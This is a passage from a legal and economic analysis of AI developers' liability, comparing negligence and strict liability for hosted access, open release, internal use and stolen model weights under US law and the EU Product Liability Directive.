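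Proving carelessness may be easier. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that every policy it studied commits the developer to securing its weights as its models near dangerous capabilities. A plaintiff could use those commitments as evidence of industry practice, and a developer that broke its own would have a particularly weak defense.

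*Stevens* also exposes a weakness in the idea that publication ends the common-law duty. A laboratory could not have protected itself by handing out anthrax to anyone who asked, because reasonable care includes refusing to distribute a dangerous material as well as guarding it. So even though a developer that has published its weights no longer needs to guard them, a court can ask whether publishing them was careless. The answer will be less obvious than with anthrax, because open models have benefits and many companies release them.

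### When publication pays

A developer that compares hosted access with open release gains financially from publishing only if

S + T > R + N

S is what the developer saves on security by publishing, and T is its expected liability for harm from stolen weights. R is the profit it gives up from hosted access, minus anything it earns by publishing. N is the expected liability that publishing creates, minus the liability the developer avoids for misuse of the hosted model.

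S and T partly substitute for each other, because under negligence a developer that has taken reasonable care isn't liable if a thief steals the weights anyway. T therefore covers only cases in which the developer spent too little on security or a jury might think that it did. T is smaller still because harm can be hard to trace to a theft. SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury or contributes to a catastrophe, so the victims of an ordinary fraud may never learn that the weights were stolen.

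The condition shows when a developer gains by publishing, but not whether the legal duty is the reason. Most developers would guard valuable weights even without a legal duty, since a competitor could otherwise take them. The duty therefore affects the decision to publish only through the extra security it requires and the liability it creates.

Suppose a developer would spend $12 million on security over a model's life if it had no duty to guard the weights, and $20 million if it did. There is a 0.5% chance that thieves will use the weights to cause $1 billion of harm, and a 40% chance that the developer would then have to pay, so its expected liability for theft, T, is $2 million. Let N also be $2 million, as in the earlier example, where victims of an open model recovered their losses 60% of the time.

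| Profit given up by publishing (R) | Without the duty | With the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | Publishes | Publishes |
| $10 million to $20 million | Hosts | Publishes |
| More than $20 million | Hosts | Hosts |

Without the duty, the developer publishes if R plus $2 million is less than $12 million. The duty raises that threshold to $22 million. It therefore has a perverse effect only on developers in the middle row, who publish because of it. Those in the top row would have published anyway, and those in the bottom row keep hosting and guard their weights better, as lawmakers intended.

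These figures are invented, and the real value of S is hard to estimate. In its report on securing model weights, RAND, a policy research institute, concluded that adequate protection will require investments well beyond what developers seemed likely to make. That suggests S is large but doesn't give a figure for it. S would cover measures like those in the European code, which include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption in storage and transit, background checks on staff, regular attacks by hired testers and a team to respond to alerts. Some of these measures also slow down researchers who need the weights for their daily work, and S should include that delay.

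### Who might publish to avoid the duty?

Without a reliable price for security, the condition can still be used to estimate how much security would have to cost before a developer chose to publish. Suppose a leading lab expects to earn $100 million from selling access to its best model, after paying for servers. If it published the weights, cloud companies could offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it, and the lab would lose most of that profit. Even if publication created no new liability, security and theft liability would have to cost about $100 million to make publishing worthwhile. That is enough to pay 200 security engineers $500,000 each for a year. The figure would be far higher for a lab with billions of dollars in sales. A $1 million penalty hardly affects the calculation. Such a lab would also guard its weights without any law, so the duty would account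 for only part of its security spending.

R is small, and can be negative, for a company that profits from complementary products. A chipmaker might publish a model so that people buy more chips to run it, and a social media company might do so to get free improvements to software it uses itself. If R is strongly negative, the company will publish with or without a duty to guard the weights. The duty matters when the gains from publishing nearly equal the losses, so that a few million dollars could change the decision. These companies often have large assets, though, which makes them attractive defendants if someone misuses the published model.

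For a nonprofit that sells nothing, R may also be close to zero, and a serious security program could take up much of its budget. The security provisions in the state laws usually wouldn't cover it, because they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A nonprofit controlled by a large company, however, would have to count that company's revenue. Nonprofits would still owe reasonable care under the common law, but victims could collect little from one that sells nothing, which keeps T and N low. The cost of security is therefore the main pressure on it. Many nonprofits would publish anyway, because openness is part of their purpose. The duty could change the decision of a nonprofit that had doubts about its model's safety and couldn't afford to guard it.

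Duties to guard weights would most plausibly encourage a large lab to publish an outdated model. Once customers have moved to its successor, R falls toward zero, but SB 53 still covers the old weights until they are released. The pressure to publish is weaker if the old model has fallen behind the best open ones, because the European code stops requiring security once a more capable model is public. It is also weaker if nobody uses the model, because the developer can protect it cheaply by encrypting a single copy and keeping it offline. The pressure is greatest for a model that is too old to sell well, still better than any open model, and still running for a few remaining customers.

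### Negligent publication and deletion

A court may find the release itself careless, especially, as Ramakrishnan argues, if the developer had no adequate reason for choosing the riskier option. This raises N in the condition above. If the developer's emails showed that it had published a dangerous model to save money on security, a jury would probably not accept that as an adequate reason.

This deterrent is weaker because an attack is hard to trace to a particular open model. If victims can do so 10% of the time, even a developer certain to be found careless can expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm. Ramakrishnan's account of causation suggests courts might help. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken to sue its makers according to market share, because they could not tell which company had made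 the pills. Courts have also been more lenient about causation where the evidence of carelessness is strong. But market shares are harder to estimate for free downloads, and models differ in what they can do, whereas the drugs in *Sindell* were chemically the same. N is therefore a real cost of publishing, though probably much smaller than the harm publishing might cause.

The stronger objection to the theory is that a developer that wants to stop paying for security can delete the weights instead of publishing them. Secure deletion also ends the duty to guard the weights, as the European code explicitly states, and it leaves criminals nothing to misuse. Both choices avoid S and T and give up the profit from hosting, so none of these amounts favors one over the other. Publishing is better for the developer only if the gains in sales of other products, reputation or help from outside researchers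 exceed the added liability.

A security duty can make hosting too expensive, but it gives a developer no reason to publish a model rather than delete it. For an outdated model with no commercial use, even a small risk of liability for publishing should favor deletion. This argument is weaker for a company that sells complementary products, which may earn a good deal from publishing a model and nothing from deleting it. It is also weaker for a nonprofit that exists to share its research, since deleting a model would not serve that purpose.

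If a developer deletes an older model, researchers can no longer study it, and customers who built products on it have to switch. A developer also can't freely delete a model that is the subject of a lawsuit, because courts punish parties that destroy relevant evidence. The developer could instead store the weights offline, which avoids most of the cost of security without giving the model to anyone.

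### Lending weights to outside testers

The duty to prevent theft may have a more immediate effect on limited access. A developer that lends its weights to a university or a testing company creates another copy that could be stolen, on computers the developer does not run. If someone steals that copy, people harmed as a result could argue that the developer was careless in choosing the borrower or setting the terms. MIRI's *NTIA response* (2024), a submission by a research institute concerned with AI risk, cites Meta's first LLaMA model as a prominent leak. Meta had offered the weights to researchers who applied for them in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The developer earns little from such loans, so it could decide to refuse them even if T is modest.

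The American statutes, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, reduce one of the obstacles to lending a model for evaluation. They do not count the loan as deployment, so it does not trigger the public report that a launch requires. Both also require large developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. But neither act protects a developer from a negligence suit if the tester loses the weights. The developer's security duty also most likely continues while the tester has them, because lending a model for evaluation is not a public release.

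The European code requires signatories, with some exceptions, to have qualified outsiders test their models and to give those testers adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal calculations and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must consider the security risks of this access and protect against them, and testers must have their own security procedures. For testing after a model reaches the market, the code mentions access through a programming interface, on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies. Testers can therefore do much of their work without taking a copy of the model.

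Liability for theft is therefore more likely to change how developers provide access than to end outside testing. Instead of giving testers the weights, a company might let them work in a secure room or send experiments to its servers. This lowers the risk of theft, but it also lets the company see what the testers are doing and limit their time. Small teams may lack the money to travel or to meet strict security requirements. If a signatory searches early and finds no qualified tester, the code allows it to proceed without one, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty when it judges the risks.

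A safe harbor could deal with this problem directly by protecting a developer from liability when it lends weights to an approved tester under agreed security conditions. The developer would still have to guard its own copies, and the tester would remain liable for its own carelessness. This rule would remove part of T for loans that help find dangers, without lowering the cost of publishing the weights.

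## Does strict liability favor open release or private use over hosted access?

Strict liability favors hosted access only if victims can show which model harmed them and the rule covers the way the model reached them. If these conditions usually hold for hosted models but not for open ones, strict liability makes hosted access, the safer option, more expensive.

### Tracing harm to a model

After a cyberattack, a hosted model's logs can help show what the model contributed. An open model runs on the attacker's computer, so the developer has no such record. Ramakrishnan argues that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to choose open release, the riskier option.

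WormGPT, a criminal tool mentioned in *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), illustrates the difficulty. It writes malware and convincing phishing emails, and it runs on GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Someone who lost money to a phishing email would have to show that WormGPT had written it, rather than a person or another program, before a court could consider whether EleutherAI should pay.

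In the earlier example, a hosted model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, an open one has a 2% chance, and open release saves the developer $5 million. Suppose strict liability applies to both, and the developer's chance of having to pay for any harm is 80% with hosted access and 20% with open release. Its expected liability is then $8 million if it hosts the model and $4 million if it publishes the weights. Liability therefore increases the financial advantage of open release from $5 million to $9 million.

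Those percentages are invented, and the real gap depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot encourages someone to hurt himself, his family can usually find out which app he was using, even if the app runs on an open model. The gap is widest for deliberate misuse by someone the police never catch. Even then, logs help only a victim who knows which company to ask. If just one open model were capable of a particular attack, victims could identify the model by elimination.

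With these percentages, the difference in risk would outweigh the tracing problem only if open release were more than four times as likely as hosted access to cause serious harm. The developer also cannot withdraw published copies if investigators later become better at tracing attacks, whereas a company that hosts a model can shut it down after the first lawsuit.

### How negligence can offset the tracing problem

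Negligence has the same tracing problem, but the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless pulls the other way.

Suppose, as before, that victims can trace 80% of the harm from a hosted model and 20% of the harm from an open one. When the harm is traceable, a jury finds the developer careless 10% of the time for hosting the model with good safeguards and 75% of the time for publishing it. Expected liability is 1% × 80% × 10% × $1 billion, or $0.8 million, for hosted access, and 2% × 20% × 75% × $1 billion, or $3 million, for open release. Liability now favors hosting by $2.2 million, so it no longer pushes the developer toward the less safe choice. The deterrent is still weak, because a developer that saves $5 million by publishing would publish anyway.

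With these tracing rates, negligence favors hosting only if a jury is more than twice as likely to find open release careless as to find hosting careless. If the chances were 75% for open release and 50% for hosting, expected liability would be $3 million for open release and $4 million for hosting. Negligence, like strict liability, would then favor open release, the riskier choice. That could happen if juries are hard on hosted chatbots, the subject of most suits so far, or if they accept that an open release had enough benefits to justify it.

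Ramakrishnan slightly overstates his case when he writes that strict liability has no such counterweight. A strictly liable developer still pays for the extra harm that open release causes whenever victims can trace it to the developer. In the example, that cost remains, but the tracing problem outweighs it.

Evidence of carelessness can also help a plaintiff prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of injury more likely, and that injury happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard. The court awarded full damages, although no one could know whether a search would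 have saved him. Ramakrishnan suggests that under strict liability, where plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness, judges might demand stronger proof of causation, though he calls this speculative.

These cases help less than they seem to, because in both the defendant was known and the doubt was about whether its carelessness had made a difference. A victim who cannot tell which model an attacker used does not know which developer to sue. But if evidence of carelessness did persuade courts to accept weaker proof, so that victims could trace 40% of the harm from open models rather than 20%, expected liability for open release under negligence would rise to $6 million, compared with $4 million under strict liability.

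### What products liability leaves out

So far, the same rule has applied to both forms of release. Products liability, the most likely source of stricter liability for American developers, does not cover harm from stolen weights. According to Ramakrishnan, it also does not cover harm from a copy the developer lent to an outside tester or a model it uses only internally, because neither involves a commercial sale or distribution.

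Open release is harder to classify. Under the American Law Institute's guidance, a giveaway is commercial if it promotes another business activity. A chipmaker that publishes a model to sell more chips might therefore be subject to products liability, while a nonprofit that publishes one for research almost certainly would not.

Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical sales agent to show what the gap means for internal use. A developer keeps a model to itself but has it pitch the company's chatbots on message boards. In one conversation, the model confirms a man's delusions about his brother, and the man then attacks him. The brother can sue for negligence but not under products liability, because the developer never sold or distributed the model that caused the harm.

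Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities has nearly the opposite limits, since courts usually don't apply it to dangerous things that have left the defendant's possession. It could cover a company that tests dangerous agents on its own servers, but probably not one that publishes the weights. A noncommercial open release therefore falls outside both kinds of strict liability.

These gaps leave the developer liable for negligence but let it avoid strict liability, so they can still affect its choice. The next table continues the example and includes the $5 million that open release saves on servers and monitoring.

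| Rule | Expected liability, hosted access | Expected liability, open release | Total advantage of open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | $5 million |
| Negligence for both | $0.8 million | $3 million | $2.8 million |
| Strict liability for both | $8 million | $4 million | $9 million |
| Strict liability if hosted, negligence if open | $8 million | $3 million | $10 million |

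The last row describes a noncommercial developer that would become strictly liable if it began selling hosted access. If a legislature added strict liability for commercial products to existing negligence law, this developer's advantage from publishing would rise from $2.8 million to $10 million. The $10 million is an upper limit, because the risk-benefit test that many states use for product design would bring expected liability for hosting much closer to the $0.8 million under negligence.

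The same gap favors internal use, since a developer that never offers a model to customers avoids the stricter rule. But moving a model from public to internal use often makes people safer, and under Shavell's argument about activity levels, that is an intended result of strict liability. The effect is perverse only if the developer takes greater risks internally, for example by giving poorly tested agents access to the internet. A successful developer would also lose far more in sales by keeping a model internal than it would save in liability, so the gap is more likely to delay a launch than to prevent one.

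Courts could extend products liability to cover noncommercial releases. But because everyone who distributes a defective product can be liable for it, Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who built a free app on someone else's open model might then become liable for flaws he did not create and could not find.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union is about to apply a stricter rule to AI. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

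The directive treats software as a product, and its preamble specifically includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) says a companion chatbot for consumers would clearly qualify as a product. A victim still has to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The developer can usually defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

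Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), or damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital, injured patients might be able to claim, but the hospital could not recover its lost income under the directive.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Software supplied at no charge can still be commercial. Under the preamble, supplying it in exchange for personal data is commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other systems. Releases by nonprofits and posts to public repositories are normally exempt unless they are part of a commercial activity. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI, Data and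 Transformative Technologies* describes the exemption as narrow. A chipmaker that publishes a model to increase its sales would probably not qualify, but a university would.

Whether the directive covers a release depends more on the release's purpose than on its license. Nobel and colleagues point out that a developer can open some parts of an AI system, such as the weights, and keep others closed, such as the training data. A partly open model might not count as open-source software, but it still falls outside the directive if its developer has no commercial purpose, because the directive covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

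When a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that company, not the original developer, is liable for the model's defects. Victims then have someone to sue, but the directive gives the original developer no reason to make the model safer. Laufer and colleagues found that safety rules can backfire in this way if they apply only to the company that adapts a model.

#### Control after release

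Commercial developers cannot use the exemption, but they may still have a reason to publish. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arises after the product reaches the market, unless the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that a model still receiving updates counts as under its developer's control. A representative of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that this ignores how software develops and the different ways people use it.

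A hosted model stays under the developer's control for as long as it runs. A company that publishes the weights can argue that its control ended at release. It can also argue that anyone who removes the safeguards and markets the result becomes the manufacturer of a new product. Giving up control could therefore lower the company's liability.

These arguments have weaknesses. The developer arguably keeps control if it can still offer updated versions, and a court might decide that a model is defective from the start if anyone can easily remove its safeguards. The directive's default definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw in its initial risk assessment. Developers know that people fine-tune open models to remove safeguards, so a competent assessment would cover this.

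The rules on evidence could widen the tracing gap. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, or if the product lacks logs that the law requires. If proof is excessively difficult, they can presume causation once the victim shows that it is likely. These rules help people who already know which model harmed them much more than they help victims of an anonymous attacker. They therefore probably add more to a developer's risk of paying damages when its model is hosted than when it is open.

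#### Internal use and theft

The directive covers more internal use than American products liability does, because it applies to products a company makes for its own commercial use. The European Law Institute compares this with *Veedfald* (2001), in which one Danish hospital made a defective fluid and another hospital under the same authority used it to prepare a kidney for transplant. The EU's highest court held that the authority could be liable, even though it had never sold the fluid. By analogy, a company could be liable for defective software it developed to provide a service, though the institute warns that the court might not extend *Veedfald* to software inseparable from the service. The rule applies only if the first use is in the EU, so it may not cover an American lab testing a model on servers in California.

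A developer is not liable if it proves that someone took the product out of the manufacturing process against its will. This defense fits a model stolen before launch. It is less certain to apply to a model that customers could already use when thieves copied the weights.

| How the model causes harm | US products liability | EU directive | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for consumers | Likely if the court treats the app as a product | Yes | Yes |
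| Open release for business reasons | Arguable | Yes, though control may end | Yes |
| Noncommercial open release | Almost certainly not | No | Yes |
| Stolen weights | No | No if stolen before launch; otherwise unclear | Yes |
| Internal use | No | Possibly, if the use is commercial and in the EU | Yes |

"Yes" means that the rule can apply, but a victim could still lose. In Europe, negligence claims depend on national law, which the directive leaves in place.

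### Should open-source developers be exempt?

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that liability should not depend on openness at all, and that an open model's benefits to the public do not excuse its developer from taking due care. He traces some people's assumption that nobody can sue over donated software to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, a donor's generosity made no difference to liability, and legislatures later created only limited safe harbors.

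Choi's comparison is a good reason not to exempt noncommercial developers from negligence, but it does not solve the tracing problem. EleutherAI would owe the same care as a company that sells hosted access, yet a victim would find it just as hard to connect a phishing email to GPT-J. Choi's conclusion is partly compatible with the EU's exemption, since people harmed by an exempt model can still bring fault-based claims under national law.

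The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, recommended to the US Senate that developers be strictly liable when someone maliciously uses model weights that the developer published or that thieves copied. This would close most of the gaps in products liability. Covering both cases is important because strict liability for stolen weights alone would make guarding a model riskier than publishing it. A developer that hosts its model would be liable for malicious use of stolen weights even if its security was excellent, and it could avoid that risk by publishing them.

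Such a rule would still apply only when victims can identify the model. In theory, courts could correct for this by increasing damages. If victims can trace harm from open models one time in five, a court would award five times the harm, or $5 billion for a $1 billion attack. The award for a hosted model would be $1.25 billion. Expected liability would then be $20 million for open release and $10 million for hosting, the same as if victims always recovered their losses. But judges would have to estimate how often tracing fails, and the developer would need $5 billion to pay the award for an open model.

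Ramakrishnan also objects to strict liability for every kind of misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses what he has learned to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would think its developer should be liable merely because the model taught him well. A rule limited to abnormally dangerous abilities would avoid this result, but someone would have to decide which abilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid without human help surely would, but the ability to find weaknesses in complicated code is harder to classify because it might help either attackers or defenders.

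### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Poor tracing and gaps in coverage make strict liability too lenient toward open release, but it can also be too harsh when developers ignore benefits to outsiders. Suppose that, compared with hosting, open release would provide $12 million in benefits to safety researchers and others who pay the developer nothing, save the developer $5 million, and add $10 million in expected harm. Society would gain $7 million from open release. A developer that always had to pay for harm would still host the model, because it would count the $5 million saving and the $10 million cost but not the $12 million benefit.

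With the 80% and 20% chances of having to pay, the developer would publish this model after all, and society would gain. But it would make the same choice if the model were worthless to outsiders, because weak tracing works like a subsidy for all open models. Under negligence, a court could consider the $12 million when deciding whether publishing was reasonable, if the developer could prove the benefits.

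The benefits of open release may grow as more models acquire dangerous abilities. If attackers can already choose from many models that find security flaws, one more open model might help defenders more than it helps attackers. Ramakrishnan uses this possibility to argue against strict liability for dangerous abilities, but acknowledges that no one yet knows whether AI will favor attack or defense.

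Shavell and Weil would combine strict liability with subsidies for AI's benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains a model to answer particular questions. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine, and each answer is worth $1 more than the user pays for it. One person uses the information to hurt himself, at a cost of $500,000. Answering leaves society $500,000 better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $500,000 and might train the model to refuse. A $5 million grant would not change that decision if the company received it whether or not the model answered.

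This reply is persuasive for the millions of small decisions built into a model's behavior, but weaker for the choice of how to release a model, which a developer makes only once or a few times per model. A government could pay for a particular open release, or for researchers' access to a hosted model, without valuing every answer. It would need to judge each release's risks and benefits, but courts have to do that under negligence too.

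Strict liability could also lead a developer to reserve its best model for business customers or its own research, even if the public would gain more from it. Ramakrishnan notes that consumer chatbots create more liability than equally profitable services for businesses, partly because some consumers have mental health problems. Negligence also discourages developers from serving consumers, but strict liability does so more strongly. Ramakrishnan cites research crediting legal protection for manufacturers with reviving vaccine development, which offers some support for this concern.

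### Developers abroad

A victim can recover money from a foreign developer only if a court has authority over the company and can reach its assets. American courts generally require that the defendant directed its business toward the state where the victim is suing. A foreign lab that sells hosted access to customers there has probably done so, but one that uploads weights for anyone to download may not have. Even if an American court ruled against the lab that uploaded weights, courts in its own country might refuse to enforce the judgment.

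Liability can therefore encourage foreign developers to publish their models' weights rather than host the models, under either negligence or strict liability. If victims could collect 40% of the time from a foreign lab that hosts its model for American customers, but never from one that only publishes the weights, hosting would add $4 million of expected liability in the example and open release would add none.

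The European Union tries to solve this problem by giving victims someone closer to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorized representative in the EU are also liable. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable, and so can a distributor that fails to name a responsible company within a month. These rules suit physical goods better than downloads, because a person who downloads model weights directly may have no importer or shipping company to sue. A website that hosts the files is liable as a distributor only in limited circumstances, such as when it lets consumers buy from traders and presents the product as its own. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

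Foreign open models also limit what liability can achieve at home. Nobel and colleagues describe models from Chinese labs such as DeepSeek as rivals to proprietary Western systems. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese open models would match his company's newest hacking abilities within a year and a half, according to an interview that Ramakrishnan cites. If liability made American models more expensive or less helpful, some users would switch to foreign ones, and anyone they harmed would have neither logs nor a developer within reach. Because these foreign models are available anyway, an American company that published a model no more capable than they are would add less danger than the example assumes.

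Local companies that offer foreign models to customers are easier to sue than the foreign developers. In Europe, a business that builds a foreign model into its product is liable as the manufacturer of that product. In the United States, products liability can apply to every commercial distributor of a defective product, which might include a cloud company that sells access to a foreign model. Neither rule helps the victim of an attacker who downloads the weights and runs the model at home.

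## What happens when the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

Even victims who identify the right model and win in court may not be paid in full. A developer is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Large companies can be judgment-proof too, because an AI catastrophe could cost more than almost any business owns.

Limited funds alone weaken deterrence but do not make liability favor the less safe choice. If the developer in the earlier example has $200 million and no insurance, and always has to pay up to that amount, its expected liability is $2 million for hosted access and $4 million for open release. Liability still favors hosting by $2 million, but open release saves $5 million, so the developer chooses open release.

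### How much money does each rule need?

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how much care a company takes when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Under strict liability, a company that can pay in full minimizes the cost of care, x, plus the expected harm, p(x)h. A company whose assets, A, are smaller than the harm, h, minimizes x + p(x)A instead. It has less to lose from an accident, so each dollar of care saves it less. A company with almost no assets takes no care. Care rises with assets and reaches the best level, x*, only when the company could pay for the whole harm.

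Under negligence, a company that spends x* owes nothing, so it compares x* with the cost of taking less care, x + p(x)A. If A is very small, taking less care is cheaper, and the company behaves exactly as it would under strict liability. But Shavell proves that as its assets grow, the company switches to x* before they reach h. Negligence has this advantage over strict liability because reasonable care removes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

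The same logic applies to the choice between hosting and publishing. Suppose hosting costs $5 million more than publishing, and courts always treat hosting as reasonable care and publishing as careless. Under strict liability, hosting lowers expected liability from 2% of A to 1% of A, so it pays only if A is more than $500 million. Under negligence, hosting lowers expected liability from 2% of A to zero, so it pays if A is more than $250 million.

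| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $250 million | Publishes | Publishes |
| $250 million to $500 million | Publishes | Hosts |
| More than $500 million | Hosts | Hosts |

This advantage depends on a careless developer paying for all the harm its model causes, including harm that would have happened anyway. In the example, half the expected harm from an open model would also have happened with hosted access. If courts made victims prove that publication caused their injuries, and so excluded that half, the expected liability for publishing would fall to 1% of A. The developer would then need the same $500 million under negligence as under strict liability.

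Negligence also has no advantage when a company is deciding whether to do something dangerous at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Under strict liability, the utility ignores any loss above $100 million, while under negligence it ignores all losses if it runs the plant carefully.

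### A $200 billion harm and three safety programs

Ramakrishnan applies this theory to AI with a hypothetical developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety programs. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows the costs under strict liability.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of the harm | Cost to society, including expected harm | Cost to the developer, including expected liability |
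|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society. It costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents an additional $1.8 billion of expected harm. But it reduces the developer's expected liability by only another $45 million, so under strict liability the developer chooses the basic program.

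Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant reason to adopt either of the two better programs, depending on how closely courts' standard of reasonable care tracks the risk. His numbers support this only in part. If courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it would bear with the basic program. But if courts require the comprehensive program, complying costs $200 million, and the developer is better off choosing the basic program, the worst of the three, and risking bankruptcy.

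The developer would need at least $30 billion in assets under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability, for the comprehensive program to be worthwhile. It would choose even the advanced program only if juries were fairly predictable. If juries would always find the basic program careless, the developer would prefer the advanced program only when the chance of juries finding that program careless was below 40%.

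Some precautions make a disaster less damaging rather than less likely. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the less damaging release. Under negligence, it might have a reason if the extra precaution could persuade a jury that it had been careful.

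Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule strengthens the position of a company's lawyers, because they can tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection from ruin. He says they could not do this under strict liability. That goes a little too far, since a strictly liable company also reduces its chance of ruin by preventing accidents, and the basic program pays for itself under either rule.

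In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan extend Shavell's model in more realistic directions and find that negligence may produce less care than strict liability. This can happen when a court sets the standard of care too low. For example, a developer with $50 billion would choose the comprehensive program under strict liability, but under negligence it would stop at the advanced program if courts treated that as reasonable care.

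### When a company near ruin gambles

Liability can have a perverse effect when it brings a company close to bankruptcy. Suppose a developer has $300 million and can pursue one of two projects. A well-tested product will earn $50 million. A hastily built AI agent has a 30% chance of earning $200 million and a 70% chance of losing $100 million, and it is more dangerous to the public. The agent loses $10 million on average, so a developer with no debts chooses the well-tested product.

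Now suppose the victims of an earlier model win a $400 million judgment. With the well-tested product, the company would have $350 million, not enough to pay, and its owners would be left with nothing. With the agent, the company would have a 30% chance of ending up with $500 million, enough to pay the victims and keep $100 million. That chance is worth $30 million to the owners, so they prefer the agent. The victims would then collect $260 million on average, rather than $350 million.

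The threat of another lawsuit hardly changes this decision. If the agent had a 2% chance of causing a new disaster, the owners' expected gain would fall only from $30 million to $29.4 million, because they have almost nothing left to lose.

This effect is perverse because the developer would have chosen the safer project without the judgment. But a bank loan of the same size would create the same temptation, and the owners can act on it only while they control the company. Creditors who see the danger may force the company into bankruptcy first. The effect also requires a large debt from earlier harm, not just the possibility of future liability.

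The possibility of bankruptcy can make a company more careful than its assets would suggest. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If lawsuits are the main threat to those profits, the company may take more care than the harm alone would justify. But if poor sales are the main threat, safety spending makes bankruptcy more likely, and the company takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts.

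Trout thinks the second situation fits many AI startups, which lose money while they race for customers. For them, falling behind a competitor is a more immediate danger than a rare catastrophe. He cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with low operating margins. Those studies are consistent with the theory, but he notes that a simple lack of money for safety could produce the same pattern. If a startup cuts corners because it is running out of cash, liability has failed to prevent the problem but has not caused it.

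### Could the leading developers pay?

Trout tests whether AI companies could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. He chose that amount because it is about the most liability insurance a single company can buy. His figures come from mid-2025 or earlier.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, each with net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the startups did not pass. Mistral had revenue of about $30 million a year and Cohere about $100 million, and much of what such companies own would be hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Anthropic had revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, so it might have been able to raise the money from investors. OpenAI was harder to judge. It lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024, but investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. Its investors might have paid the bill to protect their stake,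 or rushed to sell. Trout thought xAI was better placed than most startups because of Elon Musk's wealth and the company's large supercomputer.

Trout expected the startups to end up either easily able to pay or far from able to, so his 2025 figures are a poor guide to which of them could pay now. The figures are more useful for comparing startups with established technology companies. Even that comparison assumes that victims can collect from the parent company, which may not be true if a separate subsidiary released the model.

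The bigger limitation is that the $20 billion figure measures how large a disaster insurers could cover, and an AI disaster could be much larger. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) compares possible AI catastrophes with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that passes Trout's test might still be unable to pay for a disaster the size of Katrina, and no company could pay for one the size of the pandemic.

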